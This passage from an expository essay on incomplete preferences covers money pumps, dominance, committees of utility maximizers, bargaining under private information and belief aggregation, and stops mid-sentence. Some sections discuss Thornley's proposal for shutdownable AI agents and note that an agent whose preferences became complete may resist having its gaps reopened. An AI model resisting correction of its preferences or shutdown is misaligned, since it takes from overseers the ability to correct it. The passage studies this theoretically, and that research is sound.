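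But deferring in this way isn't always reasonable. Francis and Gustafsson compare a gamble that yields A+ on heads and A on tails with one that yields A on heads and A+ on tails. Once you know how the coin landed, you will prefer one of them, but before that you should be indifferent.

The argument for taking the right box is that it stochastically dominates the left. Roughly, one lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some level. The right box gives you the same chances as the left, but of better versions of the same things. Bader (2017) argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* that we should use this standard even when we can't compare some outcomes.

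Suppose someone also offers you the right box without its dollar. Whatever is in the box, you would prefer to have the dollar too. Without the dollar, the right box gives you the same chances of A and B as the left, so it seems you should be indifferent between the two. By transitivity, you should prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it says you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He adds that the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness.

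Francis and Gustafsson argue that you must be indifferent between two boxes if they offer the same chances, which a defender of the left box might deny. Their argument assigns an apple, an orange and some poison to three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
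| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each step swaps the poison with a piece of fruit. Everyone can compare fruit with poison, and it shouldn't matter which of the two you get in which of two equally likely states. So you should be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and therefore between the first and the fourth. The only difference between those two is that the apple and the orange are swapped. Francis and Gustafsson assume that states in which two gambles have the same outcome don't affect which is better, so we can ignore state 3. You should therefore be indifferent about which side of a fair coin gets you the apple and which gets you the orange.

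A committee of expected utility maximizers takes the right box because each member expects to gain a point, even though the committee has no preference between the boxes in either state. In the sweetening tree with a 50% chance of an A+ offer, the committee had no preference between the plans, although one had a better outcome in one state and no worse outcome in the other. Both results occur because each member averages its own scores across the states. A member's gain in one state can outweigh its loss in another, and we don't know the size of these gains and losses if we know only that the members disagree in some state.

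Bales and colleagues object that this kind of verdict depends too closely on the odds. Suppose A goes in the right box only if a die lands on six, and B goes there otherwise. Hare's favoured theory permits an action if it is best on at least one way of completing the agent's preferences, so it now lets you take either box, although the dollar is still in the right one. The committee also permits either box. The left box is now worth about (2.67, 1.67) and the right about (2.33, 5.33), so the first member objects to the right box. This seems reasonable, because the first member prefers A, and the left box is now much more likely to contain it.

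### When a better lottery has no better outcome

In Hare's puzzle, A+ is better than A, although they never occur in the same state. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024), since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, describes two lotteries where no possible outcome of one is better than any possible outcome of the other. Two people will each live as an artist or a banker, and neither life is better than the other, even with a small improvement to the artist's life.

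Under the first lottery, a fair coin decides which of them is the artist and which is the banker. Under the second, both are artists with the improvement if the coin lands heads, and both are bankers if it lands tails. Each person has a half chance of being a banker under either lottery, but the second makes the artist's life they might get instead an improved one. So the second lottery is better for each of them, and seemingly better overall.

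Yet neither of its outcomes seems better than having one artist and one banker. Tarsney and colleagues find it plausible that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, a principle they call Negative Dominance. This principle conflicts with the judgment that the second lottery is better. One way to remove the conflict is to deny that the two lives are incomparable, but Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for people committed to incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance.

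Suppose the committee's two members score a plain artist's life (3, 1), an improved artist's life (4, 2) and a banker's life (1, 5), and add their scores together.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One artist and one banker | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| Two improved artists or two bankers | (8, 4) | (2, 10) | (5, 7) |

The first member would object to two bankers and the second would object to two improved artists, but both prefer the gamble between those two outcomes. Alice and Bob had the same reason to accept the stranger's coin flip between two deals, though each would have blocked one of the deals.

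This is harder to accept when the committee represents a single mind. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and is neutral about risk. Someone offers her a coin flip. With one result she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and with the other she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either trade to what she has, but on average she would gain one of each. Lederman finds it strange that she should have to prefer the coin flip if she doesn't care about gambling for its own sake.

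He shows, however, that this preference follows from modest assumptions. Mira should be indifferent to a fair bet that involves only marbles or only matchsticks. By independence, she should also be indifferent to rolling a four-sided die whose results are gaining four matchsticks, losing four matchsticks, gaining four marbles and losing four marbles. Now suppose she also gets four marbles whenever she loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever she loses four marbles. This improved roll is better than keeping what she has. Two of its results give her four marbles and change her matchsticks by −4 or 0, which together are worth the same to her as four marbles and a loss of two matchsticks. Likewise, the other two are worth the same to her as four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles. The improved roll is therefore worth the same to her as the coin flip, so she should prefer the coin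 flip to what she has.

Lederman develops an alternative theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but gives up independence. A committee of expected utility maximizers can't adopt this theory, because the committee's preferences always satisfy independence.

Francis and Gustafsson think that Negative Dominance places too much weight on overall rankings. They compare a job that pays $160,000 and offers 35 days of vacation with an even gamble between two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The first job offers $10,000 and five days more than the gamble does on average. Someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts could reasonably prefer it to the gamble without preferring it to either of the other jobs. On this view, Mira prefers the coin flip because she expects more marbles and more matchsticks from it, and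 she doesn't need any special liking for gambles.

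## Whether an agent that follows a plan still has incomplete preferences

An agent that follows a planning rule might look to an observer just like a utility maximizer that wanted the chosen plan's result all along. In the comments on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, Petersen calls this worry trammelling, a word he says he made up. His planning rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans and remember the options it refused. The worry is that an agent using it will come to behave as if its preferences were complete, either at once or after enough choices.

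### Permitted plans and the plan an agent picks

In Petersen's example, an agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both results. It knows about both choices from the start. Suppose the agent is the committee from the earlier examples, with scores of (3, 1) for A, (4, 2) for A+, (1, 5) for B and (2, 6) for B+, and that each member adds up the scores of the two results. The last column gives the weights on the first member's utility for which a single utility maximizer could make the same choices.

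| Results | Total scores | Weight on the first member |
|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | (7, 3) | 5/6 or more |
| A and B | (4, 6) | None |
| B+ and A+ | (6, 8) | 1/2 to 5/6 |
| B+ and B | (3, 11) | 1/2 or less |

The committee discards the plan that yields A and B, because both members do better with B+ and A+. It may carry out any of the other three plans, each of which is also the best plan for some utility maximizer. The weighted-sum theorem implies that this holds for every undominated plan if the members have the same beliefs and can choose between plans at random.

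Wentworth makes a similar objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He thinks the agent somehow picks a permitted plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Nobody knows beforehand which plan it will pick, but that doesn't answer the objection. If an agent's preferences were sure to become complete over time, we would still call that trammelling, even if we couldn't predict which complete preferences it would end up with. On Wentworth's view, Petersen's rule only moves all the trammelling to the first moment.

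Petersen replies that we have to distinguish what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent does. He and Eric Chen, his co-author on this part of the argument, imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but this doesn't show that it prefers that one. In the same way, an agent that takes B when it could have had A, A+ or B may take A+ if it gets the same offer again.

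Complete preferences that fit the agent's behaviour in one case can also give wrong predictions in another. Suppose the agent never takes A from these three options, and we conclude that it is indifferent between A+ and B. We would then expect it to take B+ whenever it chooses among A+, B and B+. But the agent has a gap between A+ and B+, so it might take A+.

Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean that the set of permitted options shrinks as the agent makes more choices. On this definition, an agent that knows its whole decision tree is never trammelled, because the plans it discards at the start were never permitted, and picking one of the remaining plans doesn't make it compulsory.

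In later comments, Wentworth separates the preferences that go into the agent's decision rule from those an observer could infer from its behavior, and asks whether the inferred preferences still have gaps. An agent with such gaps would refuse to pay to move between two kinds of outcome, in either direction, but would pay for improvements within each kind. Petersen's definition doesn't answer this question because it concerns what the agent might have done. Petersen sees his results as grounds for optimism, but hasn't worked out how his rule would combine with the further conditions in Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can shut down.

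Another reader points to the sweetening tree, where an agent that starts with A and can foresee the offer of A+ always swaps A for B. An observer who saw only that swap would think the agent preferred B to A. Petersen answers that the agent may end up with either A+ or B and isn't required to favour one of them. This is true, but it won't reassure a designer who wanted an agent that never chooses to swap one option for another when it prefers neither.

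### When new options come as a surprise

Petersen accepts that trammelling can occur when an agent hasn't thought of some of its options. Suppose an agent in the souring tree sees only a choice between A and B. It takes B, and someone then unexpectedly offers it A-. If the agent uses Petersen's rule, it will always keep B because it passed up A. It will act as if it preferred B to A-, even though it has a preferential gap between them.

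Three of Petersen's propositions limit how far this can go in decision trees without chance events. Proposition 7 covers surprises that add no new outcomes. For example, an agent might take B over A and then discover that it can still go back to A. It remains free to choose either, because an option that is acceptable among many alternatives stays acceptable when some of them are removed.

Propositions 8 and 9 cover surprises that do add new results and assume that the agent's preferences are transitive. According to Proposition 8, the agent can still choose freely among the options in front of it if it has a gap between each pair of them and doesn't prefer any other option, available or not, to any of them.

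Proposition 9 applies when the options fall into comparability classes. The agent can compare any two options in the same class and has a gap between any two in different classes. Its choice is then guaranteed to stay free among at least as many options as there are classes, however many surprises it meets.

Suppose a traveller can spend one, two or three nights by the sea or in the mountains. They prefer more nights to fewer in either place, but have no preference between any stay by the sea and any stay in the mountains. The options therefore form two classes of three options each. The traveller is first offered two nights in either place and picks the mountains. The table shows what happens if they then receive surprise offers and accept every one the rule allows.

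| Holiday held | Surprise offer | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains, 2 nights | Sea, 1 night | Refuse, having passed up 2 nights by the sea |
| Mountains, 2 nights | Sea, 3 nights | Accept or refuse |
| Sea, 3 nights | Mountains, 1 night | Refuse, having given up 2 nights in the mountains |
| Sea, 3 nights | Mountains, 3 nights | Accept or refuse |
| Mountains, 3 nights | Sea, 2 nights | Refuse, having given up 3 nights by the sea |
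| Mountains, 3 nights | Sea, 3 nights | Accept or refuse |

The traveller can now choose freely only between the two longest holidays, which is the minimum that Proposition 9 guarantees. They behave as if they were indifferent between these two and preferred both to anything shorter. In the comments on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, Thornley grants that we can always describe an agent that avoids dominated options as indifferent among the options that remain and as preferring them to the rest.

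Another unexpected offer would show that the gap is still there. If the traveller holds three nights by the sea and someone offers them four nights in the mountains, they may accept or refuse. A traveller who was indifferent between three nights by the sea and three in the mountains would have to accept.

Proposition 9's assumption is demanding because many ordinary gaps don't divide options into classes. The committee has a gap between A and B+, but it prefers both to A-, whose scores are (2, 0). Since the committee can compare A- with each of them, A- would have to be in the same class as both, which is impossible because the committee can't compare A with B+. Similarly, a large enough sum of money might settle the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The assumption fits Thornley's proposal better, because he wants an agent to have a gap between any two courses of events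 in which it shuts down at different times.

### What behaviour can reveal

In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post, Thornley describes an agent that trades A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. If each swap shows that the agent likes what it gets at least as much as what it gives up, then it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A. An agent with complete preferences would therefore be indifferent between them and would accept B+, but the Caprice Rule allows an agent to refuse.

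A critic answers that a utility maximizer could make these same moves if it ranked A highest and cared only about what it ended up with. The first two swaps bring it back to A, and it doesn't have to take the shortest route.

Repeated trials would help here if we reset the agent before each one, offer it a single choice and let it keep the result. A utility maximizer that ranks A highest takes A every time. If the agent sometimes takes B over A and sometimes takes A over B+, no single utility function fits, because taking B over A requires u(B) ≥ u(A) and taking A over B+ requires u(A) ≥ u(B+), but u(B+) is greater than u(B). Thornley's training method in *The Shutdown Problem* also uses repetition, giving agents less reward if they keep choosing courses of events of the same length.

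Variation between trials could also come from mistakes or changing tastes, so it helps to see what the agent will pay for. Thornley notes that an agent following the Caprice Rule can refuse to pay to shift probability between A and B, and also between A and B+. He says an agent with complete preferences can't refuse both. Whether he is right depends on the size of the payment.

Let s be the value of the improvement that turns B into B+, and f the fee for a swap, both measured on the same scale as utility. A utility maximizer refuses to pay f to swap B for A only if

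u(A) − u(B) ≤ f.

It refuses to pay f to swap A for B+ only if

u(A) − u(B) ≥ s − f.

A utility maximizer can refuse both offers only if the improvement is worth no more than twice the fee (s ≤ 2f). If the fee is $1 and the improvement is worth $5, two refusals therefore rule out a utility maximizer. If the improvement is worth only $1, two refusals don't rule one out, because a utility maximizer that is indifferent between A and B could also refuse both.

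We could also use payments to test for trammelling itself. An agent in the souring tree reliably keeps B when offered A-, as if it preferred B. Thornley asks whether it would also pay anything to make B more likely and A- less likely. If it wouldn't, it lacks a willingness to pay that we normally expect to come with a preference.

However, these tests are limited if the agent foresees them. Suppose the committee knows that a fair coin will decide its situation. On heads, it holds B and can pay for A, and on tails, it holds A and can pay for B+. Each member values B+ one point more than B and loses a quarter of a point if the committee pays the fee.

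| Plan | Expected scores |
|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | (2, 3) |
| Pay for both swaps | (2.25, 3.25) |

A planner that compares expected scores would discard the plan of refusing both swaps. Paying for both leaves the chance of A unchanged and replaces B with B+, much as John and David's contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni. In general, paying for both gains each member s/2 − f on average, so refusing both is dominated exactly when s > 2f. This is also when two refusals would have proved that the agent wasn't a utility maximizer.

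The weighted-sum theorem implies that any behaviour that belongs to a single undominated plan could also come from a utility maximizer. To observe a gap in the agent's preferences, we would have to compare different plans, for example by watching several copies of the agent or by running trials that it didn't expect. Wentworth is therefore right about a committee that plans for everything at the start, if it meets the theorem's assumptions, but an agent that faces its decisions as separate problems can still show gaps.

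Petersen agrees that having several permitted options isn't enough to make an agent refuse such payments, which is why Thornley's proposal has further conditions. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that if an agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and meets other conditions, it will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent wouldn't pay merely to change those probabilities.

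### Whether the gaps would last

Some readers doubt that gaps in an agent's preferences matter much. One argues that an agent with gaps is very close to one with complete preferences because it lacks only a simple tie-breaking rule, and that the choice of rule probably makes little difference. Another says that anyone who can build an agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality can just as easily build a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, which wouldn't need it.

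Such an agent is easy to build, but its tie-breaking rule has to be consistent. An agent that took A over B and B over A+ would have a cycle, because it already prefers A+ to A. Adding the two members' scores avoids this problem.

But the choice of rule affects which swaps the agent will pay for. With equal weights, B's total is two points higher than A's, so the agent would pay almost that much to swap A for B. With a weight of 0.9 on the first member, A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 1.4, so it would pay to swap B for A. The original agent could refuse to pay for either swap, so a tie-breaking rule is no use if we want an agent that refuses.

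The reader who calls the two kinds of agent close also points out that it isn't enough to leave out the tie-breaking rule, because the agent must also never adopt one itself. Thornley concedes that this is a serious limitation of his proposal. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it could lead the agent to choose y. But an agent with a gap between x and y loses nothing by its own standards if it comes to prefer x, because it will then choose x, which it already found acceptable. It may therefore be indifferent to completing its preferences.

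Indifference gives the agent no reason to close its gaps either, but the agent won't resist if accidents or outside pressure occasionally close one. Once the agent prefers x, it has the ordinary reason to keep that preference, so it may resist attempts to open the gap again.

Thornley credits Tim L. Williamson, presumably the Columbia decision theorist Timothy Luke Williamson, with an argument that agents would often want to keep their gaps. As Thornley reports it, turning gaps into preferences would lead the agent to choose between other options in ways that look bad to it now. Thornley had read only a short version of the argument and wasn't convinced.

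Suppose the committee came to prefer A to B+ and B to A+. Either change would be harmless alone, but with both, the committee would choose A and then B in Petersen's two-choice example, which is worse for both members than B+ and A+. This gives the committee a reason only to avoid filling the gaps in its preferences inconsistently. If it filled them all using one fixed set of positive weights on its members' utilities, it would never choose a dominated plan.

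Fixed weights can even be an advantage. Suppose the committee takes A over B+ without knowing that another choice will follow, and then takes B over A+. It ends up with total scores of (4, 6) when it could have had (6, 8). Petersen says that agents with complete preferences would make mistakes in the same class of situations, but an agent with fixed weights wouldn't make this one, because it applies the same weights to both choices even if it doesn't foresee the second. Petersen's rule for surprises doesn't prevent the loss, because it compares the new results with the options the agent knew it was passing up but ignores what would have followed those options.

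The committee could avoid the loss by treating its first choice as binding. If it took A over B+, it would then have to take A+ over B. But then each free choice would settle later ones, and the committee would increasingly behave as if its preferences were complete. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post suspects that the Caprice Rule already works like this, adding a preference whenever the agent chooses between options it had no preference between. Thornley accepts that an agent's preferences could become complete in this way, but only after it had chosen among a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

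Thornley also suggests training an agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, including the gaps, for its own sake. The agent would then have a reason to resist accidental changes and to forgo the advantages of fixed weights. He says he wouldn't want to rely on this.

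## When members would not agree on a joint utility function

John and David were in a good position to sign their pizza contract because they thought ahead, knew each other's tastes, agreed about how likely each pizza was, and could follow any swap with another. A committee without these advantages might fail to agree, or might have nothing to gain from an agreement.

### Short-sighted traders

John and David think ahead when they sign but not when they trade. This makes sense if the foresight came from a designer or a training process. Thornley accepts this in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, but points out that coherence arguments were supposed to show the stronger claim that capable agents would realize on their own that they should complete their preferences.

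Thornley thinks this stronger claim is false. An agent that thinks ahead while trading can use the Caprice Rule and keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that never thinks ahead won't notice what it missed.

Another reader thinks that cyclic preferences need outside pressure too. An agent that considers only the current offer would keep paying to go around a cycle, because each swap gives it something it prefers. But the reader finds it odd that a process could train an agent to avoid dominated strategies without also training it to think ahead.

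Thornley gives a case in which a designer cannot guarantee that a short-sighted agent avoids a dominated result. The agent faces one of two equally likely series of offers. In the first, taking B leads to an offer of A+, and in the second, taking A leads to an offer of B+. Whichever option the designer tells the agent to choose, it has an even chance of a dominated result.

But other things matter besides that chance. The table uses the committee's scores from the earlier examples: (3, 1) for A, (4, 2) for A+, (1, 5) for B and (2, 6) for B+.

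| What the agent does | First series | Second series | Expected scores | Chance of a dominated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin between A and B, then keeps what it has | A or B | A or B | (2, 3) | 1/2 |
| Takes B, then A+ if it can | A+ | B | (2.5, 3.5) | 1/2 |
| Takes A, then B+ if it can | A | B+ | (2.5, 3.5) | 1/2 |
| Recognizes the series and takes the improved option | A+ | B+ | (3, 4) | 0 |

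Either fixed ranking gives each member half a point more than the coin flip does, because the designer has told the agent to accept a swap at the second offer that the veto rule would block. The designer therefore still has a reason to close the gaps, although an agent with foresight would do better.

Thornley uses an agent with complete preferences to warn against minimizing the chance of a dominated result. Suppose that taking A- leads to A+ with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the agent with A-, while taking A always leaves it with A. Taking A- is less likely to be a mistake, but if A- is worth 0, A is worth 10 and A+ is worth 11, it yields only 6.6 on average, compared with 10 for taking A. Thornley concludes that we learn more from these cases about the value of committing a short-sighted agent in advance than about incomplete preferences. A designer who, like Thornley, wants an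 agent with gaps in its preferences can also accept some losses to keep those gaps.

### Members who hide how much they care

The simplest pizza contract works for any utilities that fit the members' rankings, so neither John nor David needs to know how strongly the other feels. When olives are on the menu, they need this information, and if only David knows how much he would mind giving up anchovy, he may exaggerate to get a better deal.

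*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that private information of this kind generally makes some worthwhile deals fail. The model has a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. Suppose the object's value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of its value to the other, and each knows only their own value. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer's value was higher. That would happen half the time and produce an average gain of 1/6, counting no trade as zero.

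No scheme achieves this if each trader can refuse to take part, each lies when it benefits them, and nobody else contributes money. The result covers every possible set of bargaining rules because any game the traders might play has an equivalent scheme in which they report their values to a broker and have no reason to lie.

It is expensive to get both traders to report their values honestly. Suppose the broker charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither gains by lying, because a trader's own report affects whether they trade but not the price they face. But on every trade the broker loses an amount equal to the entire gain from that trade. This loss averages 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

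Without a subsidy, the traders do best by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. Buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at 0.5.

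To find the average gain, let d be the buyer's value minus the seller's. Positive values of d have a probability density of 1 − d, so the gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64.

| Scheme | Smallest difference that leads to a trade | Chance of a trade | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with a subsidy of 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Best without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 |
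| Most profitable for a broker | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |

The traders miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only about 16% of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are the least valuable. A broker who arranges trades for profit lowers the total gain further and keeps half of what is left. The random draw that helped John and David doesn't help here, because the theorem already covers schemes that trade with any probability.

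The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, but this stops working if values in between have even a small probability. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, reports that Preston McAfee found further exceptions when traders can exchange any quantity of a good instead of a single object. The problem also shrinks when there are many traders. *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* ranks market rules by how quickly the lost share of the gains disappears as the market grows, and finds that a single market-clearing price does as well as any in the worst case. Small negotiations lack this remedy, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, still treats the theorem as basic to understanding why they fail.

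The best reply for committees is that members could sign an agreement before learning their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that each trader knows their own value before deciding whether to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found schemes that produce every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but a trader who knows their own value may expect to lose under them. Members who did not yet know their values could accept such a scheme and expect to gain 1/12 each. Members of a single mind might also be able to inspect one another. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* considers contracts that disclose private information only under agreed conditions, but expects them to require substantial resources.

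### Members who expect different things

Wentworth and Lorell assume that John and David agree about which offers are likely. Suppose instead that John thinks each of the three offers is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas, while David thinks each is pepperoni with probability 0.6 and any other pizza with probability 0.1. John will agree to give up his veto for certain only if David gives up his with a probability of at least 4/9. David expects to lose a lot of anchovy to pepperoni, so he will accept a probability of at most 3/14. Making John's concession random as well doesn't produce a deal.

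Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, and in this example they do. Suppose both members give up their vetoes outright, and John pays David something they each value at 0.1 points whenever someone offers pepperoni. John expects to make 0.6 payments, and David expects to receive 1.8. By their own estimates, John gains 0.02 points and David gains 0.114.

#### Why one set of beliefs doesn't fit

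The members can agree on a plan, but economists have found that a group like this generally can't become an ordinary expected utility maximizer. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and never to choose a dominated plan. Only a group that takes its beliefs from a single member, a dictator, meets these conditions.

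Alice and Bob's cake shows where the difficulty lies. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. By reasoning like Harsanyi's, a group that respects their shared preferences between plans must score each plan as

a × (0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Alice's utility if green) + b × (0.1 × Bob's utility if red + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green),

where a and b are weights. If the group had a single probability for red, it would weigh what happens if the cake is red against what happens if it is green in the same ratio for both people. In this formula, the ratio is nine to one for Alice and one to nine for Bob. No single probability fits unless a or b is zero, and then one person's wishes don't count.

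Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved results of this kind for Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty. If the group only has to follow preferences that all its members share, it must have a dictator. If it must also prefer a plan whenever one member prefers it and nobody objects, having a dictator isn't enough, because the dictator may be indifferent between two plans when another member isn't. The members would need to have the same beliefs or the same utilities. These results assume that the members' beliefs or utilities differ in sufficiently independent ways, and there may be exceptions when they don't.

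Some economists respond that a group shouldn't respect every shared preference. Alice and Bob both want to bet on the cake's colour only because they have opposite beliefs and opposite interests. Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that society needn't follow it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that a group with a suitably restricted unanimity condition can average its members' beliefs as well as their utilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the remaining problem that people may agree about a probability only because each lacks information that another has.

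If a group averages its members' probabilities, the result also depends on whether they average before or after learning something. Suppose Alice and Bob both receive a clue that is nine times as likely if the cake is red. Alice's probability for red rises from 90% to about 99%, and Bob's from 10% to 50%, so their average rises from 50% to about 74%. But if the group had averaged first and then updated on the clue, it would have gone from 50% to 90%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proves that, under some modest conditions, a group can both maximize expected utility and update correctly only if it combines beliefs geometrically. In this example, that means multiplying the members' odds and taking the square root. After the clue, their odds are 81 to 1 and 1 to 1, which combine to 9 to 1, or 90%.

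These proposals suit a planner who decides for other people, but Alice and Bob are bargaining for themselves. Each expects 27 from the bet and 20 from half a cake, so neither has a reason to give up the bet just so their robot can have a single set of beliefs.

The robot could instead use a utility function that depends on the cake's colour. It might treat red and green as equally likely but weight Alice's utility nine times as heavily if the cake is red as if it is green, and do the reverse for Bob. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility disappears if utilities may depend on circumstances without restriction. But the group's choices then no longer determine its probabilities, as in Nau's work on incomplete preferences.

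#### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch worked out how a machine with an undominated plan behaves as it learns more. At each step, the machine multiplies each member's starting weight by the probability that member assigned to everything it has observed so far. It then maximizes the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated from that member's own beliefs.

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot divides one cake today and another tomorrow. As before, half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30, and each person's utilities add up over the two days. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks 40%, and both think the colours are independent. They start with equal weights, and the robot sees each cake before dividing it.

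If the first cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would be best only if she had more than two-thirds of the total weight, so the robot cuts it in half. It does the same if the first cake is green. On the second day, the weights depend on both cakes.

| Cakes seen | Ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's | Alice's share of the weight | Second cake |
|---|---|---|---|
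| Both red | 0.36 to 0.16 | 69% | All to Alice |
| One of each | 0.24 to 0.24 | 50% | Half each |
| Both green | 0.16 to 0.36 | 31% | All to Bob |

Alice expects 20 from the first cake and 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 from the second. Bob expects the same, because he assigns two green cakes the same probability that Alice assigns two red ones. Each therefore expects 40.4 in total, compared with 40 if they always cut the cakes in half.

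If the arrangement continued until red cakes outnumbered green ones by ten, Alice's weight would be about 58 times Bob's, and the robot would almost always serve Alice. An undominated plan can therefore make Alice nearly a dictator if the evidence keeps favouring her, even though the members never agree to make her one.

Critch also proves that such a machine acts like a single agent that is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. Under one hypothesis, Alice's beliefs describe the world and the agent should maximize her utility function, and under the other, the same holds for Bob's. Critch calls the variable that links the two hypotheses a fiction. The committee is therefore a kind of expected utility maximizer, but nobody could describe it using a fixed utility for each division of the cake and an ordinary probability for each colour.

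The result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them. Critch notes that Alice might otherwise give up some of her weight in return for Bob's information, and that members may misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. The members must also keep to the contract after losing a bet. When both cakes are red, Bob gets nothing on the second day and would rather go back to sharing. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold them once their bets are settled.

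### Choices that no one can undo

A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument works only if the members can reverse their trades. In the reader's example, John would rather be free than in prison, and in prison than dead, and David wants to live. The committee prefers John free and David dead to John in prison and David dead, but has no preference between either of these and John dead and David alive. The pizza contract would have the members trade John in prison and David dead for John dead and David alive, and then trade that for John free and David dead. They can't do this, because the first trade would require bringing David back to life and the second would require bringing John back.

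A second reader answers that the example doesn't require death, only that some trades have zero probability. If nobody will ever offer John and David pepperoni for their anchovy, they gain nothing by agreeing to accept that trade. An observer could also describe them as a utility maximizer that prefers pepperoni to anchovy, because they will never face the offer that would prove this wrong.

The first reader replies with a case in which the possible outcomes have a real chance of happening. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat with room for only one of them may come. The reader expects bargaining to fail and one man to kill the other. The second reader doesn't see how this is relevant to the argument, because John and David now have two incompatible aims and no third outcome that would make their preferences strongly incomplete.

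That answer is right about strong incompleteness, but they could still agree to draw lots. If neither would board otherwise, a fair draw gives each a half chance of living, so both should prefer it. A joint utility function with equal weights would describe their agreement. The difficulty is that, after the draw, the loser would have a strong reason to break it.

Another reader suggests that the members could avoid the problem of irreversibility by trading "John dies tomorrow" while both are still alive. This helps only if they can arrange every step before the first irreversible event.

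### Delayed agreements and pointless ones

Some of these obstacles leave a gain that the members could collect later. The two castaways need only a way to enforce their draw, and a short-sighted committee can wait for a designer. Buyers and sellers with private information would make more trades if they learned each other's values or someone paid the subsidy. But they might never make those trades, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers all bargaining rules, including those that let the traders keep negotiating.

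In other cases, the members have no reason to complete their preferences. They gain nothing from agreeing to trades that can't happen, or from a contract that gets them only what they could get by planning together. They may also lose more by making a contract than they gain from it. With three equally random offers, the original pizza contract gains John and David 0.048 points each, so neither would sign if he lost more than that in the negotiations.

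Alice and Bob still want to complete their joint preferences by settling on a plan, even though their beliefs differ. Their different beliefs only remove the reason to require that the plan maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities under a single set of beliefs, because at least one of them expects to do worse under such a plan than with the bet.

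## Whether a market has a utility function

Wentworth came to the idea of committees by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximize. Markets are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit, because traders compete for any sure profit. The coherence argument implies that a market should have a utility function. Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that it generally doesn't, citing what economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent, a single utility maximizer whose choices would match those of a whole market. Whether such an agent exists depends on which choices it has to match and which contracts the traders can sign.

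### Two traders, coffee and tea

Suppose a market has two traders, Clara and Tom, who own 100 units of coffee and 100 units of tea between them. Clara always spends 80% of her wealth on coffee and 20% on tea, and Tom does the reverse. They behave this way if their utility functions are

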